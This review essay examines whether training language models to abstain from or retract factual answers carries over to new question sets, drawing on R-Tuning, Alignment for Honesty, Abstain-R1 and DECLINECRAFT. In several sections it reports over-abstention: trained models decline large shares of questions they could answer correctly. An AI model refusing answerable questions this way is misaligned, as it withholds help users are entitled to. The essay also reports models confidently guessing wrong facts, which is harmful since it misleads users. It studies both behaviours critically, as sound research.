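# Whether abstention trained on one set of factual questions carries over to another

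## Abstention, retraction and how transfer is measured

Large language models often get facts wrong in the same fluent, assured wording they use for correct answers. One remedy is to train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, or to retract wrong answers. Developers can do this with a few thousand example questions, but users will ask many others, so the training has little value unless it carries over to those. For example, a model that has learned to retract wrong answers about where politicians were born should also retract wrong answers about celebrities' families.

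### Why models answer questions they cannot answer

The questions here are closed-book. The model gets no article or search engine, so it has to answer from its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with a student who studies beforehand and takes the exam without notes. In this sense, a model "knows" a fact if it gives the right answer when asked.

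In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered all three times it was asked, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate its text collection. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and many appear too rarely for that. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, their theorem implies that the pretrained model will get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text. It would not apply to a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else, so the argument does not show that a finished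 model has to guess.

Later training could suppress the guessing, but the usual tests reward it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing still scores higher on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

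Some benchmarks score abstention. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 hard closed-book questions to 36 models, told them to answer only if confident, and computed an index by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Only three models scored above zero. Scores have risen a good deal since. On *All evaluations*, the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the most correct answers, 68%, and an index of 46. Fable 5.1 therefore gives wrong answers to about 22% of the questions (68 minus 46), which means it still guesses on most of the 32% it does not get fully right.

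How often a model guesses is separate from how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false answers to nearly 59% and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the same test. *KGHaluBench* treats this as over-abstention, meaning that a model declines questions it would have answered correctly. Establishing that requires finding out what the model would have answered, because a high abstention rate alone doesn't show it.

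### Declining before an answer, retracting after one

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and places it on a spectrum that includes hedged and partial answers. In the narrow sense, a model abstains when it replies "I don't know" without giving any answer. A model retracts when it names somebody and then, immediately and unprompted, adds that the name is wrong or does not fit the question. It need not supply a better one. Where the difference doesn't matter, "abstention" covers both.

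To decline in advance, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer will be correct, but to retract an answer it needs only one fact that rules out the name it gave. For example, a model that has named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City can retract that answer if it recalls that she was born in Chicago, even if it could not name any politician who fits.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) test whether models retract wrong answers that they have the knowledge to catch. They write a question and an answer into the conversation, with the answer in the model's own turn, and let the model continue. A collection of such items is a continuation dataset. To check that the model has the relevant knowledge, they ask it separate verification questions ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?") and keep a wrong answer only if the model's replies imply that it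 doesn't fit the original question. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, without special training, retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers. The models' retractions were usually correct. The figures leave out wrong answers that the model could not have caught, which may be the majority in ordinary use.

### Questions nobody can answer, and questions this model cannot

Some questions can't be answered by any model as written, and a careful reader can tell why from the wording. "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" rests on a false premise. "What is the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010?", which Roberts and colleagues found in a standard test set, lacks context because the answer depends on when someone asks. "Name a child of Joe Jackson" has several right answers, but its wording doesn't show whether a given model can supply one.

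Wen and colleagues define answerability as a function of the question alone, and confidence as a function of the question and a particular model's response. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, uses question–answer pairs to distinguish what is unknown to everyone from what is unknown to one model. Knowledge is unknown to everyone if no correct pair exists. It is unknown to one model if correct pairs exist but that model, under every possible wording of the question, gives the right answer a probability below some threshold. A larger model can answer many questions of the second kind, but a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize remains unanswerable because he won only one.

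This matters for transfer because a model can learn to decline unanswerable questions by picking up features of wording, such as impossible premises or missing dates, that don't help with Joe Jackson. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned open models on the Known-Unknown Questions set and found that they also got better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions in a different set, SelfAware. This is a kind of transfer, but the "unknown" questions in both sets are unanswerable, so the result is no evidence that the models got better at spotting gaps in their own knowledge.

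### How developers train abstention

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a finished model on example inputs paired with desired outputs, and each step adjusts the parameters to make the desired output slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can then use the scores to teach abstention, for instance with a type of reward function, described by Wen and colleagues, that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer.

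Labels for abstention fine-tuning depend on the model being trained. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the model answers every training question before fine-tuning. Questions it answers correctly keep the correct answer as their training target, and the rest get "I don't know". The same question can therefore have opposite labels for two models, so a dataset made for one is partly wrong for the other. For retraction, Yang and Jia take answers whose correctness they have checked and append "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer".

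Labels made this way are noisy because a lucky guess is counted as knowledge and a right answer in an unexpected format is counted as ignorance. The second error can be common. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. A model may also give the right answer under one wording of a question and not another, so a label may depend as much on the prompt as on the model. One remedy is to sample ten answers per question and keep only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. An and colleagues instead fit a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the model has the answer, and fine-tune only on the quarter of the questions where that prediction is most clear-cut. Yang and Jia apply this kind of probe to answers already written and take its output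 as a sign of whether the model treats the answer as correct. A classifier used this way is called a belief probe.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Four quantities describe how well a model retracts:

- Retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers
- Retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted
- False-retraction rate = correct answers retracted ÷ all correct answers
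- Coverage = answers left standing ÷ all questions

The ten answers below are invented.

| Question | Model's answer | Correct? | Retracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | yes | no |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | yes | no |
| Composer of *The Planets* | Gustav Holst | yes | no |
| Year of the Battle of Hastings | 1066 | yes | no |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | yes | yes |
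| A writer born in Oran | Albert Camus | no | yes |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | no | yes |
| Painter of *The Night Watch* | Vermeer | no | no |
| Longest river in France | Seine | no | no |
| First person to reach the South Pole | Robert Scott | no | no |

Five of the ten answers are wrong, and the model retracts two of them, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. It also retracts one of the five correct answers, so the false-retraction rate is 1/5, or 20%. Two of its three retractions are therefore of wrong answers, which makes precision 2/3, or 67%. The model keeps seven of the ten answers, so coverage is 70%.

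A model that retracts every answer has 100% recall but is useless. Its precision drops to 50%, the share of all its answers that were wrong. Precision alone is just as easy to game, since a model that retracts only the Almaty answer has 100% precision but 20% recall.

Yang and Jia made a fine-tuned model retract nearly all its answers by steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. The vector pushed the model towards treating an answer as false. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, recall reached 100% and precision fell to 50%. Combining everything into a single score can be similarly misleading. On Jackson and colleagues' index, a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

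When a model abstains before answering, there is no answer to mark right or wrong, so the scorer needs another record of which questions the model should have declined. An and colleagues use the original model's performance, counting a question as known if the model got it right before fine-tuning. Precision is then the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and the closest equivalent to a false-retraction rate is the share of known questions that the fine-tuned model declines.

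The definition of abstention recall is less settled. An and colleagues divide the number of correct abstentions by the number of unknown questions. Wen and colleagues add to the denominator any question that the model should have answered but got wrong. Suppose a model declines 30 of 40 unknown questions and gives wrong answers to 10 known ones. Its abstention recall is 75% by the first definition and 60% by the second, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable.

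### What can change between two sets of questions

A test is in-distribution if its questions come from the same set as the training data (different questions, same source) and out-of-distribution if they come from another set. Transfer is the degree to which precision and recall hold up out of distribution. The term covers several changes that have little to do with one another:

- Subject matter. The training questions may be about birthplaces and the test questions about case law. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, no single developer's models led in all six domains.
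- Fame of the people asked about. As Kalai and colleagues point out, models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, which many texts repeat, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary.
- Form of the question. "Name a writer who was born in Oran" sets two conditions, and the model can check an answer against each. "Name a child of Joe Jackson" asks for a single relation.
- Base rate of wrong answers. Yang and Jia aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but for Qwen2.5-7B, which knew few of the celebrities, 1,000 of the 1,142 answers in one test set were wrong. Precision moves with this rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same.
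- Wording of the prompt. Yang and Jia added the single word "is" after the answer, so that the model could not simply stop there. On one of their two sets, recall for an untrained Llama-3.1-8B rose from 26% to 57%, and precision slipped from 90% to 83%. On the other set recall barely moved.

Most out-of-distribution tests change several of these at once. An and colleagues train on quiz questions and test on search-engine queries, science exam questions and a set collected specifically to defeat GPT-4. Moving from Yang and Jia's questions about professions and birthplaces, which come from the public database Wikidata, to their questions about celebrities' families changes at least the subject, the form and the fame of the people named. If recall then falls, we can't tell why from the score alone. To find the cause, we need tests that change one thing at a time, as Yang and Jia do when they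 add "is".

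## The case that abstention is a general skill

A language model may process questions it can answer differently from questions it can't, even before anyone trains it to abstain. If so, fine-tuning only has to teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is in the internal state that goes with lacking a fact. That state would be the same whether the missing fact is a birthplace, a boiling point or the name of a celebrity's daughter, so abstention learned on one subject should carry over to all the others.

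The training data gives this view some support. A few thousand quiz questions, some with answers and some with "I don't know", contain nothing about which chemistry questions a model can answer. If a model trained on them declines mainly the chemistry questions it would have got wrong, it must be using information it already had. The probe that An and colleagues fit to a model's activations suggests that the activations contain usable information of this kind.

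A rival explanation is that a model could learn to decline whatever looks hard, without using any information about its own knowledge. Questions about obscure people or exact dates, for example, are hard for almost every model.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, called refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that it doesn't depend on any one task and improves with training on several. Their method has four steps:

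1. The pretrained model's own answers, one per question, sort the training questions in the usual way, into a "certain" set (answered correctly) and an "uncertain" set (the rest).
2. Every question gets its correct answer as the training target, including the questions the model got wrong. After the answer comes a fixed prompt asking whether the model is sure, then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
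3. The model goes through these texts once in supervised fine-tuning. It learns to produce the answer and the closing statement, but not the question.
4. At test time, the model writes an answer, and the experimenters add the same prompt and let it finish the sentence "I am". Its confidence is a weighted combination of the probability of the answer and the probability of the statement about certainty.

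A model trained this way always answers and then flags its doubts. Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant that abstains in the narrow sense, by replacing the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is not known". For another variant, they had the model answer each question ten times and assigned "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This sorts the questions without checking any answer against a reference. On new kinds of factual question, this second variant beat the standard method at all three model sizes, which fits the idea that the useful signal is already in the model.

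The main score is average precision (AP). It ranks a model's answers from most to least confident and rewards it for putting correct ones at the top:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Pₖ is the share of the k most confident answers that are correct, and Rₖ is the share of all correct answers found among those k. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. AP is 100% if the wrong answer ranks last, 92% if it ranks third and 64% if it ranks first. AP doesn't use a cutoff below which the model abstains, so a model that became equally less confident about everything would keep the same score. A higher AP therefore can't come from general caution alone, but AP also doesn't measure how many correct answers a model would withhold in use.

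### What R-Tuning's tests showed

Zhang and colleagues trained 2023 models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on two question sets. ParaRel has short factual questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", and MMLU has four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. The researchers split each set by domain, trained on part of the first half and tested on both halves. The "out-of-domain" questions are new kinds of question from the same collection, in the same format, which is a milder change than moving to another dataset.

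After abstention training, the 13B model's AP on the new ParaRel domains was 77%, against 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. On the new MMLU subjects it was 77% against 67%. The smaller models benefited much less. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher in two of their four out-of-domain comparisons, including 78% against 75% for the 7B model on ParaRel. Part of the 13B gap on ParaRel comes from the ordinary fine-tuning baseline, which did worse at 13B than at 7B.

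The multi-task experiment trained models on ParaRel, MMLU and three other datasets, then tested them on HaluEval-QA, which they had not seen. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same five datasets at every model size, by 74% to 72% at 3B, 77% to 76% at 7B and 80% to 76% at 13B. This is the paper's main evidence that abstention is a meta-skill, but it is weak. The result isn't compared with R-Tuning on a single dataset, so it doesn't show that variety helped. HaluEval-QA also supplies background text with each question, as three of the five training sets do, so it isn't a closed-book test.

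### From quiz questions to other sources

Two other groups moved between datasets. Both trained Llama 2 chat models, also from 2023, on TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, had the 7B model answer each question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. They trained the model to respond to every other question by saying that it didn't know the answer. After supervised fine-tuning on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions, the model declined to answer 84% of the unknown questions in a TriviaQA test set and 72% of those in Natural Questions, a set of queries typed into Google. The original model, with only a prompt telling it to admit ignorance, declined 54% and 55%. About half the gain on TriviaQA therefore carried over to Natural Questions.

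In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) trained a 13B model on only 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which it could answer before this training. They compared several ways of writing the training targets, and two did best. One put a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before each correct answer, chosen by how often the model got the question right in ten tries, and used an apology if it never did. The other made each of the ten tries a training example and replaced the wrong answers with the apology, so a question the model got right seven times would appear seven times with an answer and three times with an apology.

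The "prudence score" measures abstention as the share of questions the trained model declines, out of those that the original model failed and the trained model still doesn't get right. The confidence-phrase method scored 59% on TriviaQA and 51% on the unambiguous part of Natural Questions. The ten-example method scored 68% and 65%. Most of the behaviour carried over to questions from another source.

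In these models, abstention carried over to other subjects and sources but not to another format. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the two scores were 3% and 10%. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can always guess and be right one time in four. Adding 284 MMLU examples to the training data raised the ten-example method's score to 79%, but the model then declined to answer 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

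### Is it only a general rise in refusals?

A model trained to say "I don't know" may just say it more often, whatever the question. It would then give fewer wrong answers on any test set, which would look like transfer. To rule this out, we need to know how many questions the model declines when it knows the answer, as well as how many it declines when it doesn't.

Some high refusal rates don't show that abstention is a general skill, because the tests contained only questions the models should have refused. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, and Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model refused 98% of questions about invented entities. One of Zhang and colleagues' sources, SelfAware, also has 2,337 answerable questions, but they left those out.

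Cheng and colleagues' main measure, the "truthful rate", has a similar weakness. It adds correct answers to justified refusals. They counted 75% of the questions in Natural Questions as unknown, so a model that declined every question would have scored 75%, while none of their methods scored above 72%.

Better evidence comes from putting the two refusal rates side by side:

| Method | Test questions | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined |
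|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, replaced answers, 13B | ParaRel, training domains | 84% | 17% |
| | ParaRel, new domains | 86% | 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | TriviaQA | 84% | 43% |
| | Natural Questions | 72% | not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, confidence phrases | TriviaQA | 59% | 11% |
| | Natural Questions (unambiguous) | 51% | 14% |
| Yang and colleagues, ten examples per question | TriviaQA | 68% | 16% |
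| | Natural Questions (unambiguous) | 65% | 24% |

Of the three, only Yang and colleagues report the rate of lost correct answers on both their training source and a new one. Cheng and colleagues, who call this loss an "alignment tax", report that the total share of correct answers on Natural Questions was 20% with the prompt alone and 16% after fine-tuning, but they don't report how many known questions the model declined.

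Zhang and colleagues don't report the rates in the table, but their other figures imply them. The original 13B model got 34.5% of the questions in the new ParaRel domains right. After training, the model answered only 30.2% of the questions, and the original model had got 69% of those right. So 20.8% of all the questions were ones that the original model got right and the trained model still answered. The trained model declined another 13.7%, which is 40% of the questions the original model got right.

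Wherever both rates are available, the models decline unknown questions far more often than known ones, even on new material, so training did more than make them refuse more often. However, they also decline more of the questions they know when those questions come from outside their training set. By the same calculation, the share of known ParaRel questions declined rose from 12% to 37% for the 3B R-Tuning model and from 16% to 49% for the 7B model. The 13B model is an exception on MMLU, where the share fell from 43% to 37%.

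Some of this loss is appropriate, because a well-trained model should decline some questions that the original model answered correctly by luck. Both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues count a question as known if the original model got it right once, and in a harder set more of those correct answers are lucky guesses.

Yang and colleagues built two question sets that show the clearest separation between what the model declines and what it answers. One asks who wrote particular scientific papers published in 2023, which the model couldn't have known. The other has easy questions that the model wrote itself and had answered correctly. The model trained to express its confidence in words declined 80% of the first set and under 4% of the second. A general rise in refusals can't produce that gap. However, every question in the first set has the same form and gives an unfamiliar title,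 so the model may have been reacting to how hard the questions looked.

Two other results bear on that possibility but don't settle it. Zhang and colleagues gave their sorted training questions to a different model, GPT-3.5, and its answers usually varied more on the "uncertain" ones, so the labels partly reflect how hard the questions are for models in general. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. If abstention depended only on general difficulty, these labels should work nearly as well as Llama 2's own, but the truthful rate on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 69% and 62%. However, the sets made for the other models also had more "I don't know" labels, which would make Llama 2 refuse more in any case.

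### Newer methods

Researchers still defend the view that abstention is a general skill with tests across datasets. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on ParaRel alone. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" to every answer. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. "Sure" earns a reward if at least five of the ten answers fall in the same group, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from settling on the same wrong answer every time. An and Xu count "unsure" as abstention, but it isn't retraction in the sense used here, because the prompt asks for it.

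They also trained a model with R-Tuning on the same questions and counted its correct answers before and after training. The percentages below are for Llama3-8B and are shares of all questions. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| After R-Tuning | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| After An and Xu's method | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

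R-Tuning eliminated most of the correct answers on all three sets, but the abstention score did not reflect this loss. The score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. After R-Tuning, Qwen2.5-7B reached 84.5 on Natural Questions while answering only 4.5% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored 84.0. The objection is right in this case, and mostly a tendency to refuse carried over.

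An and Xu's method kept about 90% of the correct answers on TriviaQA and 80% on SciQ. Its abstention F1 was 62 on TriviaQA and 53 on SciQ, compared with about 48 and 51 for declining every question, so its advantage on SciQ is slight. On Natural Questions it kept fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

An and colleagues claim strong generalisation for their later method, which fine-tunes on the clearest quarter of TriviaQA. For Llama3-8B, abstention F1 was 74 on TriviaQA, 78 on Natural Questions and 59 on SciQ. They also report an F1 score for answering, which falls when a model withholds correct answers. This was 81 on TriviaQA and 82 on SciQ, but only 54 on Natural Questions. When they reran R-Tuning on these three sets, its combined scores were at most about five points lower. On SimpleQA, which was built to be difficult for GPT-4, abstention F1 was 95 and answering F1 was 18. Nearly all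 SimpleQA questions are beyond an 8B model, so it can score very well on abstention while being poor at identifying the few it could answer.

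## The case that trained abstention stays tied to its training data

Fine-tuning reduces a model's error on its training examples, and any rule that separates the questions labelled "answer" from those labelled "I don't know" will do that. One such rule is to decline when the fact isn't in memory. Another is to decline when the question is about a minor politician, which may work nearly as well on the same data and be easier to learn. Rules like the second are shortcuts, which work because of a regularity in the training data that may not hold elsewhere.

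Suppose a hypothetical training set has 500 questions about famous politicians, of which the model can answer 450, and 500 about minor politicians, of which it can answer 50. If the model declines every question about a minor politician, its abstention recall and precision are both 90%, and they will stay near 90% on new questions from the same source. If it is then asked to name the children of celebrities, every question names somebody famous, so it declines none of them and recall drops to zero, even if it has never come across most of the children.

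People who hold this view can accept that a model's activations carry information about what it knows, as An and colleagues' probe suggests. They claim only that training doesn't have to use that information when an easier cue is available. The model may instead learn to abstain on a certain type of question or when the prompt contains a certain phrase, or may even just learn to decline a certain share of questions regardless of their content.

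### Learning how often to decline

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of time-sensitive questions that each come with a long document. Some questions have no answer, and the model should reply "No Answer" to them. One asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, when she was unmarried. The test is open-book and measures whether the model can tell if a text answers the question.

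Their reinforcement learning gave 1 point for a correct "No Answer" and up to 2 points for a correct answer (word overlap with the reference answer, plus a point for an exact match). Declining an answerable question earned nothing, and neither did answering an unanswerable one. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds apart. If a share *u* of the questions is unanswerable, and the model's attempts at the others earn *r* points on average, then

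- always declining earns *u* per question
- always answering earns (1 − *u*) × *r* per question

Answering scores higher than abstaining when *r* is greater than *u* / (1 − *u*). In the training set for the easier half of TimeQA, 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, so *r* only has to exceed 0.14, which even a poor model can manage. If half the questions are unanswerable, *r* has to exceed 1.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on each mixture. With the original mixture, the model declined 351 of 2,866 test questions, or 12%. That is almost the same as the share of unanswerable questions in training, though the match may be a coincidence. Only 123 of the 351 were unanswerable, a precision of 35%, but this is well above the 11% that random refusals would give. Recall was 38%. With the balanced mixture, the model declined all 2,866 questions, so it had perfect recall without distinguishing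 unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

Penalties also change how often a model declines to answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model to say "I don't know" and then explain what information was missing. When declining an answerable question carried no penalty, the model declined 82% of the unanswerable questions in their test and 36% of the answerable ones. A one-point penalty lowered these rates to 68% and 20%. When they left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the rates were 4% and 0.5%. All three versions declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, so the model had learned more than how often to decline. But its rate of declining depended on the training mixture and the rewards, and that rate may be wrong for a different set of questions.

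### From time-sensitive questions to other sets

Zhou and colleagues tested their TimeQA models on SQuAD 2.0, HellaSwag and MMLU. Like TimeQA, SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a supplied passage, and 1,531 of the 3,000 questions they sampled have no answer in the passage. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. HellaSwag and MMLU are both multiple-choice, so the researchers made 12% of the questions unanswerable by removing the correct option.

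The rates below come from their counts. Each cell shows the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, then the share of answerable questions it declined. "Easy" questions give explicit dates, while "Hard" ones use vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s".

| Model and training | SQuAD 2.0 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 83% / 71% | 15% / 15% | 8% / 6% |
| 1.5B, supervised, Easy | 69% / 45% | 18% / 9% | 12% / 8% |
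| 1.5B, supervised, Hard | 58% / 39% | 8% / 8% | 7% / 7% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning, Easy | 0.7% / 0.3% | 2% / 0.1% | 3% / 0.1% |
| 7B, before training | 13% / 1% | 3% / 3% | 7% / 3% |
| 7B, supervised, Easy | 69% / 22% | 14% / 8% | 17% / 5% |
| 7B, supervised, Hard | 67% / 24% | 3% / 3% | 8% / 2% |

Abstention learned through reinforcement learning hardly transferred. The model trained on TimeQA-Easy declined 38% of that dataset's unanswerable questions but under 1% of those in SQuAD, which also supplies a passage with each question. One SQuAD passage says that pharmacies in the Netherlands often use the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol. When asked which country no longer uses the symbol, the model answered "Netherlands". It answered other SQuAD questions correctly, so it could still read a passage.

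The version trained on TimeQA-Hard declined one unanswerable question in SQuAD, two in HellaSwag and one in MMLU. This is weaker evidence because reinforcement learning had also made the model avoid abstaining on TimeQA-Hard itself, so it had little abstention to transfer.

Supervised fine-tuning on Easy carried over to SQuAD better than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they conclude that abstention is difficult to generalise to other domains. After this training, the gap between the 7B model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable SQuAD questions grew from 11 to 47 points. The 1.5B model declined fewer unanswerable questions than before, but its gap still grew from 11 to 23 points because it declined far fewer answerable ones.

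On the multiple-choice sets, no gap exceeded about 12 points. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved from quiz questions to MMLU. Defenders of general abstention can reply that these tests change the task as well as the subject. Noticing that a passage gives no husband for 1966 is different from judging that none of three continuations fits, so a model could fail at the second and still recognise missing information in passages on any subject. That difference doesn't explain the reinforcement-learning result on SQuAD, where the task stayed much the same.

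Zhou and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on one half of TimeQA and tested it on the other. The scores are the percentage of responses that exactly matched the reference:

| Training | Tested on Easy | Tested on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Easy | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Supervised, Hard | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, Easy | 42.7% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Hard | 27.9% | 26.7% |

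With supervised training, the model scored better on both halves when it trained on Hard than when it trained on Easy, but with reinforcement learning the reverse was true. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the small model earned too few rewards on the Hard questions to learn much from them.

These scores combine correct answers with correct uses of "No Answer", so they don't show how well abstention transferred. A model that declined every Easy question would score 11%, more than either supervised model. The advantage of Easy training on the Hard test is also uncertain, because the 26.7% matches a run in which word overlap was the only reward for an answer. With the reward described earlier, reinforcement learning on Hard reached 35.8% on the Hard test, six points above the model trained on Easy.

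### Dropping the instruction to refuse

Many prompts include a sentence permitting the model to say "I don't know". If every training prompt includes it, the model may learn to refuse only when it sees that sentence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by including the sentence in half of the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

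The interpretation of this result depends on the rewards in the half without the instruction. For short questions, Wang and colleagues generally give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, but they don't say whether refusals earned 0.1 in both halves.

If refusals earned nothing without the instruction, the model was trained to refuse only when told it could, and it did so. If refusals earned the same reward with or without it, the model failed to learn to refuse even on prompts like half of those it was trained on, which is stranger than a failure to transfer. Wang and colleagues also don't identify the model or the test set for this experiment, so the zero is hard to compare with a starting point.

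The experiment shows that a model can refuse under one prompt and not at all under another, even after training that included both. Tests that keep the training prompt, as R-Tuning's do, can't detect this. More varied training prompts might make refusal depend less on the prompt, but half the training prompts already lacked the instruction. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

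Their main experiments give a more favourable picture. They trained two models on quiz questions, maths problems and longer factual questions, then tested them on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data. The figures are for the version of their method that they adopted for later experiments:

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
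| Qwen3-4B | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |

MiMo cut its attempts from about 53% of the questions to about 16%, without losing correct answers overall. Refusing at random would have reduced its correct answers to about 0.6%. Qwen3 lost some correct answers, but random refusals would have left it with about 0.5%. Both models therefore still attempted a disproportionate share of the questions they could answer, on a closed-book set they had not trained on. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few correct answers.

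Wang and colleagues also checked long factual answers by hand and found that the trained Qwen3 refused about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a test of such answers. They attribute the refusals to caution the model learned on short questions. These results don't contradict the experiment without the instruction if the prompts in the main experiments contained it, because abstention could carry over to new questions while still depending on a familiar prompt.

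### Two abstention-trained models on Minecraft questions

Liang and colleagues first trained their model, Abstain-R1, with supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many kinds of question a model should decline. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems, roughly 30% of which were unanswerable because they lacked a necessary condition.

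After training, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 9% to 68% on a test drawn from the same parts of AbstentionBench and the same maths source as the training data. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set it hadn't seen in training, that share rose by only 10 points, from 30% to 40%, and the share of answerable questions it declined rose from 15% to 17%.

That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the untrained model's 9% was artificially low. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it declined 59% of the unanswerable questions without any fine-tuning. Much of the gain on familiar material may therefore have come from learning which response was expected, something a model can need to learn for one test but not for another.

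In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested Abstain-R1 and two models from an earlier project, Trust-Align, on new material. Trust-Align had used pairs of better and worse responses to train its models to answer only from supplied documents and otherwise abstain. All three started as Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

*DECLINECRAFT* has 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, which the researchers built in four steps:

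1. They saved the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and used it as the document collection.
2. A language model wrote 700 questions with answers in that collection.
3. It wrote 300 more about features from pages created after that date, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives.
4. A second model checked the questions against the old pages, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

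In the main test, a search system gives the model five passages from the old wiki. An answer counts as a correct abstention if it states that the information is missing. Claiming that copper horse armour doesn't exist doesn't count, because the passages don't rule out that it was added to the game later.

Trust-Align training raised the 3B model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but afterwards the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The other two models also abstained more and attempted fewer questions. All three were less accurate overall, because they declined questions that other models answer correctly.

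Thakur and colleagues compared these results with 40 configurations of 27 other models, counting thinking mode (in which a model writes out its reasoning first) as a separate configuration. They used these configurations to draw a frontier showing the highest rate of correct abstention that any of them reached while attempting at least a given share of the answerable questions. The three abstention-trained models lie on or near this frontier. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the models along the frontier and not beyond it, so the models abstained more but answered less.

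| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 87.7% | 78.7% |
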